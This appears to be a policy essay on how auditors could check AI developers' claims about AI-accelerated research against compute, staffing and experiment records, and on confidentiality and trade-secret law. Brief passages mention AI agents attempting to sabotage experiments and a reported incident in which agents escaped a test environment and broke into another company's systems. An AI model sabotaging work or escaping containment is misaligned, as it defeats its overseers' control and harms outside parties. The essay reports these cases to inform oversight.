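# Confidentiality and the auditing of AI developers' compute, staffing and experiment records

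## What would an auditor check, and which internal records would that take?

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, now use those models to help build the next ones by writing code, launching experiments and analysing the results. How far this has gone matters to governments, investors and anyone who worries that AI could improve faster than people can learn to control it, but most of the figures come from the developers themselves. An outside auditor could check the figures against a developer's internal records of computing power, staff and experiments. Developers are reluctant to open those records because they contain trade secrets and could help a rival or a spy.

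Several methods could reduce the conflict between confidentiality and auditing. A program could check the records inside sealed hardware (a secure enclave), the developer could release only totals and averages (aggregated reporting), or a trusted intermediary could read everything and pass on only its conclusions. Each method withholds some information from the auditor as well as from rivals, which can make a false figure harder to catch. How much harder depends on what the auditor is checking.

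### A claim worth checking

An *acceleration claim* is a developer's statement of how much AI speeds up or carries out the developer's own research and development. A prominent recent example comes from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, which published a prototype measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, in September 2026. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that, by this measure, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and is at least a collaborator on more than 90% of it.

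Those verbs are defined on a scale of automation levels that Anthropic took from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. At AL0 no AI takes part. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", which means it can complete most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. AL5 is full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes this as a system that identifies a problem, decides what work it needs, and builds, tests and deploys a solution, all without a human. Anthropic found no part of its R&D at that level.

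*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured AI's part in its model-development work. Anthropic sampled its internal work records for July 2026, including Slack messages, and extracted about 15,000 model-development tasks. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 nodes, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then studied how the work was done and how much of it AI did, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

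So Anthropic used its own models to grade its own models. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges challenges including the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method across labs.

A lenient grader would distort the results most at the line between AL3 and AL4. If 90% of the work is at AL3 or above and 26% is at AL4, then 64% is at AL3. If the grader had rated a tenth of the true AL3 work one level too high, the true AL4 share would be about 19%. "Close human direction" and "supervises" are similar enough that a grader could make this mistake honestly, so an auditor would want to regrade a sample of the tasks first.

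Nor does 26% measure speed, though readers will take it that way. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. It may be, but the step from share to speed needs an argument. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* covers an earlier acceleration claim, and reports that human code review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more. Anthropic itself cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI speeds up a fraction *p* of the work by a factor *s*, and the parts follow one another, the whole goes faster by

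$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

If half the work goes five times as fast, the total speed-up is 1/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 1.7. Even if that half took no time, the total speed-up would be only 2.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argues that public benchmarks reveal a lot about what models can do, but that showing how far AI speeds up AI development requires direct evidence from inside the companies. Existing measurements also disagree. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, notes that Anthropic's benchmarking puts its recent Mythos models on a new, steeper trend of capability growth, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. IFP concludes that a proper evaluation takes more than open letters and private company studies.

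### Reasons to shade the number, in both directions

From here on, *misreporting* means making any false or misleading acceleration claim or giving any false or misleading supporting figure, whether it overstates or understates. Misreporting need not be deliberate, but developers do have motives to do it deliberately.

Developers have some incentives to overstate how much AI is speeding up their research. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a catalogue of 14 possible metrics, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect companies to publish strong benchmark results for marketing and recruiting, and warn that weak results may go unpublished. The Chinese developer MiniMax, for example, marketed its M2.7 model as "self-evolving" and claimed that the model had handled a large share of its own reinforcement-learning research, based on internal benchmarks that nobody had replicated, according to Tom's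 Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control*. Companies also have a reason to impress investors. Anthropic is preparing to list its shares on Wall Street, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and shares are easier to sell when a company's research is visibly getting faster. This gives Anthropic a motive to exaggerate, but it isn't evidence that the company has done so.

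Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could also understate automation for fear of government intervention. IFP, for example, proposes that policymakers set thresholds for risky automated research and, once a developer exceeds one, give it incentives to move resources elsewhere. A developer just above such a threshold would have a motive to report less automation.

Companies also set their own thresholds. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety framework, has one for AI that compresses two years of past AI progress into one. The evidence that a model falls below such a threshold can be thin. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models posed very low risk of automating R&D. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's models had outgrown most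 of the company's autonomy tests, and it relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. Those staff know the work and may well be right, but an outsider can't tell without other evidence to compare their answers with.

A company can be under pressure to overstate one number and understate another in the same quarter. It might want to show its investors a high automation index and its regulator a low figure for agents' computing power. An auditor therefore cannot decide in advance whether to look for overstatement or understatement.

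### What a true claim leaves behind

An auditor cross-checks a claim by working out what it implies for each kind of record, looking at the records, and asking about every mismatch. For example, if a model leads a quarter of a company's research, it must use computing power and launch jobs that the company's scheduling software logs. The people who used to do that work must have moved to other tasks or left without being replaced.

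Even published figures allow a crude version of this check. Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August, and an analysis of more than a billion agent decisions from the same month. Together these figures imply about 45 decisions an hour for each agent slot, or roughly one every 80 seconds, which is plausible. Anthropic also reports that its after-the-fact monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, at a rate of one or two per thousand, so it must read 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. At a billion decisions a month, that leaves only two to five decisions per transcript, which seems low for agents on research tasks. The two systems probably cover different sets of agents or count different things, but an auditor would ask the company about the discrepancy, and only internal records could explain it.

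Agreement among a developer's own figures is weak evidence, since one wrong assumption can affect all of them. The auditor also needs an *independent anchor*, a record made by someone other than the developer, such as a cloud provider's bill or a payroll tax filing.

The internal records come in three main kinds, and each exists at very different levels of detail.

| Record | At fine grain | At coarse grain | Likely trace of more AI-led work |
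|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | One line per job: start and end, number of chips, team, the account that launched it, a label such as "post-training" or "evaluation" | Each category's share of computing power over a month or quarter | Computing power for the company's own agents grows faster than computing power for customers |
| Staffing | One line per person: role, team, seniority, salary, compute budget, hours by activity | Number of researchers per team, or in the whole company | Researchers spend less time writing code and more time directing and reviewing agents |
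| Experiments | One file per run: the question, settings, code changes, who or what launched it, the result, who reviewed it; transcripts of agents' sessions | Number of runs, share that agents launched, share that a person reviewed | Agents carry more runs from first prompt to finished result |

Coarse figures depend on how people classified the detailed records behind them. Compute is the clearest case. *Compute allocation* means how a developer divides its computing power among training, experiments, service to customers and *internal inference*, which is the running of AI models for the developer's own staff and research agents. These categories overlap. Much modern post-training consists of letting a model attempt tasks repeatedly and adjusting it according to the results, so "training" includes a great deal of inference. An engineer who labels an agent's work as training may be hiding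 it, or may have chosen the closest available category.

Readers can also mistake which total a percentage refers to. Anthropic reported that safety work took about 6% of its AI R&D compute in one July week, and about 12% of the compute for AI-driven R&D. Ghaffary reported this as 6 to 12% of the company's computing resources, which is a much larger total if it includes the machines that serve customers. The confusion may have been unintentional, and an auditor with a job-level log could establish within minutes which compute each percentage covers.

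Experiment records are hard to audit when researchers and AI agents share the work. For example, a researcher sketches an idea, an agent writes the code, the researcher fixes two lines, and the agent runs it. Chan and colleagues point out that companies may have to build systems to track which parts of an output are AI-generated. Without such tracking, an auditor has to reconstruct who did what from transcripts, and the result will depend on the auditor's judgement almost as much as the original claim depended on the developer's judgement.

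### Three metrics from existing records

Three metrics in the catalogue measure how automated a developer's research actually is and need little new data collection. Chan and colleagues call them relatively straightforward for companies to track.

**Researcher headcount** is the number and seniority of AI researchers, broken down by team. It excludes people who build products on top of finished models, and business, marketing and legal staff. A companion measure is the spread of researchers' performance, for which salaries or compute budgets can stand in. If AI does more of the work, headcount could fall, and the gap between researchers who use AI well and those who do not could widen. But headcount can also rise while some step, such as choosing the direction of research, still needs people, because AI that speeds up everything around that step makes each person more valuable. A growing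 research staff does not refute a claim of heavy automation. Funding cycles and the job market also affect headcount.

**Distribution of compute usage** is the amount of computing power, in arithmetic operations, that goes to each activity: pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experimentation, internal inference and deployment to customers. An auditor would look for a shift towards internal inference, especially relative to deployment. If both double, the company has probably just grown, but if internal inference doubles while deployment stays flat, the company's own staff and agents are running models much more. Of the three metrics, this one bears most directly on a claim like Anthropic's, and the authors rate it the most sensitive. It can understate automation, because a more efficient model can do the same research with less computing power, and a surge of customers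 can reduce the internal share while automation continues to increase.

**Capital share of R&D spending** is the part of the research budget that buys computing power:

$$\text{capital share} = \frac{\text{compute costs for R\&D activities}}{\text{total R\&D expenditure (labour, compute and other costs)}} \times 100.$$

A developer that spends $700 million on compute for research, $250 million on research staff and $50 million on everything else has a capital share of 70%. If machines take over work that people did, the share should rise. But if the price of computing fell by a fifth and nothing else changed, the compute bill would fall to $560 million and the share to 65%, as if automation had reversed, even though every agent was doing the same work as before. One large training run would instead raise the share. However, companies already track R&D spending for tax purposes, so an auditor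 can check the metric against at least one outside document.

None of the three measures can confirm an acceleration claim alone, and the authors recommend using their metrics in combination. For example, capital share might jump because of a very large training run or because the developer is running many AI agents, and an auditor could tell which from the distribution of compute usage. All three measures also lag, because they detect automation only after it has happened.

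Chan and colleagues raise a more serious weakness themselves, which is that companies would collect most of these figures internally, making their accuracy hard to verify. They suggest that independent third parties corroborate the results, or that companies hire outside organisations to collect the data under standard protocols. Public sources help a little. Anyone can estimate headcount from LinkedIn, and analysts have estimated compute from company spending, but not in enough detail to separate agents' work from training.

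### Detection power, and an example

Suppose the auditor has a second estimate to compare with the developer's figure. The two will never match exactly, so someone has to decide how large a gap counts as suspicious. If this threshold is low, the check will often flag an honest report, which is a *false alarm*. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes the check to miss more misreporting. *Detection power* is the probability that a check flags misreporting when it is present, at a stated rate of false alarms.

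Power has to be judged together with the false-alarm rate, because an auditor who accuses everybody has perfect power and is useless. A quarterly check with a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag an honest developer about once every five years. That is tolerable if a flag leads to a phone call, but much less so if it leads to a fine. With the same data and analysis, reducing false alarms also reduces power, so improving both requires better data or a better use of the same data.

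Suppose a developer runs five research programmes of equal size and reports on them for three months. This gives 15 cells, one per programme per month, each using the same amount of compute. The developer reports that internal inference accounts for 15% of the compute in every cell.

In 14 of the cells the report is correct. In the remaining one the true share is 45%, because someone booked the agents' work as training. The true average for the whole company is therefore

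$$\frac{14 \times 15 + 45}{15} = 17\%,$$

against a reported 15%. This is an understatement, the kind that a developer nervous about regulation might prefer, though a careless label would produce the same records. A gap of 30 points in one cell has become a gap of 2 points in the company's average.

The auditor has an independent estimate of the internal-inference share in each cell. The errors in these estimates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so if they follow a bell curve, about two estimates in three fall within 5 points of the truth. The errors are also assumed to be independent, so an overestimate in one cell doesn't make an overestimate in another more likely. This assumption favors the auditor, because fifteen estimates from the same power meter or cloud bill could easily all be wrong in the same direction, and averaging them would not remove the error.

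## What could a rival or a spy learn from those records?

The auditor in this example needs a figure for each programme in each month, because the company-wide average almost hides the mislabelled cell. A rival would want the same breakdown. An average of 15% or 17% reveals little about a developer's plans, but fifteen separate figures show which programme the agents have moved into, and when. A leak of records detailed enough for the audit would therefore be damaging. How damaging depends on which record leaks, who gets it and how old it is.

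### Compute records

A large training run appears in the schedule long before it begins. Chan and colleagues note that pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, takes months of planning and needs hardware reserved for the purpose. Suppose the schedule reserves 50,000 chips for 100 days from the start of March. Anyone who sees the entry can estimate how much training the next model will get:

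$$\text{training compute} = \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation}.$$

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the job achieves. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a peak of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for Nvidia's H800 chip and a utilisation of 15 to 35% for pre-training. At 25% utilisation, the reserved chips would perform about 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, took between 1 and 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the new run would be roughly two to ten times as large. The rival would also know that the run ends in June, and could bring forward its own release.

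The way a developer splits its resources between projects shows where it expects progress to come from. If it moves a third of its experimental compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training, it probably ran many experiments before deciding to do so. A rival who sees the split learns the conclusion without running those experiments.

Chan and colleagues rate the distribution of compute usage as highly sensitive because it reveals how productive a developer's research is and how its resources compare with those of its competitors. A rival that learns another developer built an equally good model with half as much research compute can infer that better methods exist and are worth looking for. Many developers stopped disclosing even their pre-training compute in 2024, although the EU's AI Act requires some disclosure.

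Capital share gets only a moderate rating. It shows the basic structure of research spending without exposing any technique or capability.

### Staffing records

A rival that sees a team grow from five people to forty can tell that its work is a priority, and can often guess what that work is from what the members published before they joined. Pay is more useful to a recruiter. An auditor would use salaries and compute budgets to measure the spread of performance, but a recruiter could use them to rank the staff and decide whom to hire.

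Chan and colleagues rate headcount and performance data as moderately to highly sensitive, but they don't give poaching as a reason. They expect that sharing salaries could draw public criticism or cause discomfort between colleagues, and that employees' formal objectives could reveal research strategy. Of these, only the objectives would help a rival. Headcount is less secret because LinkedIn already gives a fair idea of it. An auditor could collect team, seniority and hours by activity without names or pay. The main loss would be the measure of how far the best researchers have pulled ahead of the rest.

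### Experiment records

A log of experiments shows which methods work, but its records of failures can be worth nearly as much. Suppose 20 ideas look equally promising, only one works, and each costs $10 million to test. A rival who tests them in random order needs 10.5 tests on average, which cost $105 million. A rival who knows which idea works needs one test and spends $10 million.

Suppose the rival gets only a list of 15 ideas that failed. Five remain, and finding the winner among them takes three tests on average, which cost $30 million. The rival saves $75 million by having the list, compared with $95 million if it had learned the answer. Researchers seldom publish failed experiments, so the rival has few other ways to get such a list.

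Research budgets suggest that AI developers spend most of their research money on finding out what works. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs, the ones that produce released models, took only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The figures for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, over slightly later periods, were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. A rival who knew what worked could skip part of this work, but would still have to produce data and make the method run on its own systems.

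It isn't clear how much companies behind the frontier save by learning from the leaders. If this worked well, they should use a larger share of their research compute for final training runs. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. MiniMax's figure also depends on a rough estimate for one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. One entry in MiniMax's accounts would replace that range with a single figure, which gives some idea of what internal records add to public ones.

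### How pieces combine, and how they age

Records that look harmless on their own can reveal a lot when combined. Suppose the developer in the capital-share example publishes only one moderately sensitive figure, its capital share of 70%. A rival counts about 500 researchers on LinkedIn and guesses that each costs $500,000 a year, so labour comes to $250 million. If the rival also guesses that other costs take 5% of the budget, labour takes the remaining 25%, which implies a total budget of $1 billion and a research compute bill of $700 million.

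Combining internal records can reveal even more. The compute log might show that a project with a meaningless code name has grown from 2% to 15% of experimental compute, while the staff list shows that three specialists in long-term memory have joined it. If the experiment log then shows the project's runs failing less often, a reader can infer that the developer has found a way to improve its models' memory and will probably use it in the next model.

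Developers have good reason to be careful with figures that look trivial, because a rival might combine them with other facts. But this argument can justify withholding anything, since almost any number might be combined with something else. A developer that relies on it should be able to say which other facts a rival would need and what the rival would learn from the combination.

Most of these secrets lose value quickly. The start date of a training run is worthless to a rival once the model is out, and pay data is outdated after the next round of job offers. A list of failed methods probably stays useful longer, until the field moves on to different problems. Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. This is only indirect evidence that secrets lose value quickly, since the open models' developers may have used other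 methods, but a training recipe is worth less when anyone can download a model of the same quality.

Waiting a year to share the records would make this much safer, but it would also make the audit much less useful. Almost all of the rise in Anthropic's automation index came within six months, so an auditor with year-old records would have seen none of it.

### Rivals, thieves and readers at large

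Developers have reason to fear that rivals might gain an advantage, that criminals or foreign states might break in through an outsider's access, and that publication might show everybody how to speed up AI progress.

Rivals could benefit even if an evaluator follows every rule. Someone who has read a year of experiment logs can return all the files, take a job at a competitor and still remember which approaches failed. The worry is reasonable because developers recruit for the same skills that evaluators need, and contract terms give only limited protection against what people remember. However, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), the main study of outside access, includes no such case among the incidents it collects. It was written for RUSI, a British defence think tank, after three workshops with evaluators, security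 specialists and AI developers. Google, which would itself be subject to this kind of audit, supported the project.

Thefts and leaks of other kinds have been documented. The OpenAI case below comes from Epoch AI and the rest from Hurel and colleagues.

| Case | Way out | What got out |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA model, 2023 | Meta gave the model to approved outside researchers without adequate protection | The whole model, including its weights (the numbers that training produces), on the file-sharing network BitTorrent |
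| OpenAI's finances, 2024 | Journalists saw documents that OpenAI had shared with investors | Spending on training, research and inference |
| Google, US charges of February 2025 | A former employee, according to prosecutors | Information about the hardware and software of the data centres that train Google's models |
| Anthropic, reported in July 2025 | A contractor left a folder open to anyone | Guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models |
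| Salesloft's Drift chatbot, August 2025 | Thieves stole the chatbot's access tokens, which work like passwords | Large volumes of its clients' customer data, which the thieves searched for further passwords and keys |

The OpenAI leak is closest to what an auditor would handle, because it involved compute spending figures that the company had shown to outsiders in confidence. The Anthropic folder held something like a page from an experiment record. Business Insider, which reported on the folder, found no sign of malicious use. The suspect in the Google case was an insider, whom a ban on outside auditors would not have stopped. None of the five cases involves an auditor, but few outsiders have ever had access to such records, and Hurel and colleagues point out that companies disclose few incidents. They also say that some of the threats they describe are hypothetical.

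Anyone who can use a model can also try to copy from it without seeing internal records, by training a new model on its answers. This is called *distillation*. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek may have distilled its models. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic has disclosed that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation.

Hurel and colleagues also rate each kind of access by how much it would help an attacker. The riskiest is permission to alter a model's internals, which an auditor of compute, staffing and experiments doesn't need. Access to training data and methods gets a high rating for *capability reconstruction*, which means building a similar model from knowledge of how the original was made. This suggests that detailed experiment logs are risky too. Information about hardware and compute gets a low rating for the same danger,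 because a spy can't build a model from the number of chips it took. That is compatible with the high rating from Chan and colleagues, since a competitor can still learn a great deal about the company's plans from such information.

How an auditor gets access can matter more than what the auditor reads. Hurel and colleagues rate stolen credentials and forgotten accounts as high risks when an outsider has access to computing infrastructure, because such access is especially hard to detect and revoke. An auditor who receives an exported copy of the job log doesn't need an account on the cluster, but someone then has to protect the copy.

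Auditors would be worthwhile targets for spies. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies collect information from China's AI regulators, laboratory executives and research leads, and from the companies that run the laboratories' IT. A Chinese agency with a similar list would surely include any American body that held several developers' records. IFP expects research advances to become more valuable to spies as AI automates more of the research, so the risk would grow with the automation that the auditor is trying to measure.

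Publishing a developer's detailed methods could harm the public, which is a separate concern from harm to the developer. If a developer had learned how to make agents do research reliably, a full account would help less careful companies do the same. This is a good reason to keep detailed methods out of a published report, but a fairly weak reason to refuse access to a reader who publishes nothing. It is almost no reason to withhold headcount or capital share, which contain no methods.

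### How much do rivals already know?

Total compute is hard to hide. Epoch AI used investor documents to estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. The documents gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, so it doubled the $1 billion to estimate 2024 spending. The figures included projections for the last quarter, and Epoch warns that they may not be completely reliable.

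Estimates for a single project are much rougher. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch estimated, partly from satellite images of a data centre in Arizona, that 40,000 to 100,000 chips ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low values gives a cost of about $130 million, and the high values give about $1.2 billion. The true uncertainty is narrower, because the three inputs are unlikely to be all low or all high, but a billing record would remove most of it.

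Outsiders can also follow the totals from year to year. Epoch AI has estimated OpenAI's computing power from the electrical capacity the company disclosed for its data centres, and reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. It used such figures to argue that GPT-6 would probably return to larger training runs after GPT-5 had used less compute than GPT-4.5, though it called the spending data "quite uncertain". So a rival can already make a crude inference about the next training run without any leak.

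In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a 2026 report for IFP, Fist, Khan and colleagues argue that most or all leading developers in the US and China probably already have a good understanding of industry-level technical metrics, such as the best way to divide compute between kinds of training. They therefore think publishing these metrics would hardly change who is ahead. They also present disclosure as a return to older habits, since OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture, training and data in detail in 2020.

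They may be right that rivals know these things, but they offer no evidence for it. Companies also had less to lose by publishing in 2020, when far less money depended on staying ahead. For figures about a single company, they argue instead that the public interest outweighs commercial sensitivity, so they concede that the figures are sensitive. They also make an exception for cutting-edge breakthroughs and don't propose that the law should force companies to publish automation data.

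Auditors mostly need information that outsiders can't estimate. Epoch's breakdown, for example, doesn't separate internal inference from service to customers. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes public evidence on the automation of AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. Outsiders can already estimate a developer's total compute, so refusing to confirm it protects very little. Refusing to show a monthly breakdown by project is much easier to justify, but that record would also be the best test of the developer's claim.

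### Secrets kept from people who aren't rivals

Some records would embarrass a developer without helping a competitor much. Chan and colleagues rate data on defects in AI-generated work as moderately to highly sensitive because it could expose poor oversight and raise safety concerns. They give the same rating to data on attempts by AI systems to subvert research, partly because news of such attempts could undermine confidence in the company's products. A comparison of AI working alone with AI working alongside people could also be awkward. The developer's marketing would suffer if the mixed teams did much better, while the public might worry about jobs or losing control if the AI did better alone.

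Developers also have legal reasons to keep these records secret. A log might show that staff knew about a fault before a release, which would help someone suing the company. If a developer is preparing to list its shares, records that contradict what it has told prospective investors about its research could delay the listing or lead to shareholder claims afterwards.

A stock-market listing can also force a company to make figures public. Denain and Wu could study MiniMax and Z.ai because both companies disclosed their research-compute spending in the documents for their Hong Kong listings in January 2026. If OpenAI or Anthropic did the same, it would struggle to argue that an auditor must never see the total. Whether an auditor should see more detailed records would remain open, since neither Chinese company disclosed how it divided that compute between final training runs and other research.

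A developer's behaviour can help to show whether it is protecting a trade secret or its reputation:

- If the developer fears rivals, its objection should weaken as the records age. A refusal to show year-old compute data needs another explanation.
- A developer worried about competitors should prefer a reader who can neither compete nor publish. One worried about the finding itself will object to any reader, and even to a sealed program that reports only whether the claim holds.
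- A real secret stays secret when the news is good. If a company publishes its automation share after a strong quarter and calls the same figure commercially sensitive after a weak one, rivals are probably not the reason.

These signs can mislead. A developer that has just suffered a break-in might refuse to show anyone its records for genuine security reasons, and one that fears a lawsuit might release harmless old records. A developer can also have several motives for withholding the same page. For example, the log of an agent's attempt to sabotage an experiment may contain a valuable research method, details of an unfixed security hole and proof that nobody was supervising the agent.

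## Can a developer lawfully refuse to show trade secrets to an auditor?

A developer could reasonably call that log a trade secret, since it describes a research method that rivals don't have. Whether the developer may withhold it from an auditor depends on the auditor's authority. In a voluntary audit, the developer can refuse for any reason. When a statute or court order requires the log, its secrecy usually limits who may read it and what becomes public, but the developer still has to produce it. The bigger obstacle to checking acceleration claims is that hardly any laws require developers to produce the relevant records.

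### What counts as a trade secret

The main federal statute in the US, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, sets two conditions for a trade secret. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because people who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, from the same year, has nearly the same test. The information must be secret and have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

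A job-level compute log that only a few employees can open would almost certainly qualify as a trade secret. Total headcount probably would not, because a rival can estimate it from LinkedIn. A list of failed experiments can also qualify. Most American states base their trade-secret laws on a model text, the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. Under its official commentary, trade secrets include the results of long and expensive research that prove a process will not work. The American and European definitions also cover compilations, so a staff list combined with a compute log may be a secret even if some of the entries are public.

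Records that would only embarrass the developer are harder to defend as trade secrets. The company benefits from keeping them secret, but the American test is whether somebody else could profit from knowing them. A count of agent runs that no person reviewed, with no technical detail, might well fail that test.

A developer that shows its records to an auditor who has promised to keep them confidential normally keeps its trade secret protection. Suppliers, investors and contractors often read trade secrets under confidentiality agreements, and such an agreement is evidence that the owner took reasonable measures to keep the information secret. If the auditor passes the records to a rival, the developer can sue the auditor, and also the rival if it knew or should have known where they came from. If the secrets are published, the protection ends permanently and against everyone.

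A careless confidentiality agreement can also put trade secret protection at risk. If the auditor's promise expires after two years, or the log reaches a subcontractor who never signed anything, a court may decide that the developer didn't take reasonable measures to keep the information secret.

The risk of losing a trade secret is therefore a good reason not to publish a record, but a weak reason to withhold it from an auditor bound by confidentiality. The developer can still object that a lawsuit is a poor remedy for a leak, since a competitor would still know which experiments failed even if the developer won damages. But the developer can reduce the risk of a leak by carefully choosing the auditor and the conditions of access.

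Trade-secret law also does not give a company a general right to refuse the state. It mainly gives owners a remedy against people who take or misuse their secrets. The EU directive expressly leaves in place any rule that requires, in the public interest, disclosure to the public or to authorities. American law protects a person who reveals a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law.

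### When the developer sets the terms

If no law requires disclosure, the developer decides what the auditor sees. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes how narrow the terms can be even after a serious incident. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. "Non-public" is a much wider category than "trade secret" because it includes anything the company hasn't announced.

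OpenAI has since signed voluntary agreements with four evaluators, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may get access to source code, training data and monitoring systems. But the company settles what each evaluation needs through contracts that can end.

Restricted access may matter most when the developer is tampering with the evidence. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) and simulated a developer that sometimes replaced a model's real answer with its answer to a different input. Access to the models' internal workings was decisive for an auditing program trying to detect these substitutions. For a different task, estimating how differently a model treated two groups, more data and computing power helped the auditor more than deeper access did. These were audits of models, not company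 records, so the results apply only loosely here, but they suggest that an auditor who suspects deliberate misreporting should negotiate harder for access than one who suspects an honest mistake.

Some lawyers would rather not leave this to bargaining. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, draw on financial auditing to argue that governments should require AI audits, with professional auditors, fixed standards and official oversight. In one of their hypothetical cases, an insurance agency advertises "the fairest rates possible". An auditor's test applications show that people in certain parts of town pay more, but only with access to the agency's systems can the auditor find the reason, which is that the model relies on outdated accident data. An auditor trying to explain the inconsistencies in Anthropic's public figures would also need internal access.

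### American state laws

Three states have passed laws on the safety of frontier models, the most capable AI models. The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. California added two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026, SB 813 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) and AB 1405 (text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). Illinois went further on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large if that is later.

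| Law | Who sees what | Who may redact, and why | Who checks the redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The public sees a safety framework and a report on each new model. The state's Office of Emergency Services gets summaries of risk assessments about internal use of models | The developer, in published documents, where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law | No named checker. The developer must describe and justify each redaction and keep the original for five years |
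| California SB 813 | A state agency and the legislature get an annual report on the methods of each state-approved auditor | The auditor, on the same grounds | No named checker. The same duties to justify and keep apply to the auditor |
| California AB 1405 | The developer gets the audit report. The state publishes the auditor's registration details and standard procedure | The auditor, to protect trade secrets in its procedure | No named checker |
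| Illinois SB 315 | The auditor sees everything reasonably necessary. The public and state officials get a redacted audit report | The developer, for trade secrets, cybersecurity, and public or national security | The auditor can compare published documents with the unredacted originals |

**California's SB 53** lets a developer redact only what is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, but the developer decides what is necessary, and no official is assigned to read the unredacted original. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a violation, and excessive redaction might count as one, but someone would first have to suspect a problem.

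The right to redact applies to documents that the developer publishes. The summaries for the Office of Emergency Services are confidential, so the developer has no obvious right to black out parts of them. It has little need to, because it writes the summaries itself and can leave the details out. It submits one every three months unless it specifies another reasonable schedule. The summaries cover catastrophic risk from internal use. The California Legislature defined catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A developer could write an adequate summary without stating how much compute its agents use.

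The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Most claims about AI accelerating research would fall outside this rule because they are about productivity, as in "Claude leads 26% of our research." The Attorney General would have a stronger case if a developer told the public that people closely supervise all its research agents and its logs showed otherwise, since one of the dangers the law lists is a model that escapes its developer's control.

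Under SB 53, information from records that a developer would prefer to keep confidential can also reach the authorities through employees. A developer may not use a contract to stop certain employees from telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk. This protection covers staff who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who merely notices that someone has recorded agents' work as training may not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law still applies.

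**California's two auditor laws** regulate auditors but don't require anyone to hire them. Under SB 813, the state must set up a procedure by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. When deciding whether to withdraw a designation, the state must consider lapses in the auditor's cybersecurity, which should reassure developers worried about theft. According to GovBuddy's text of SB 813, developers don't have to engage such an organisation or undergo an audit.

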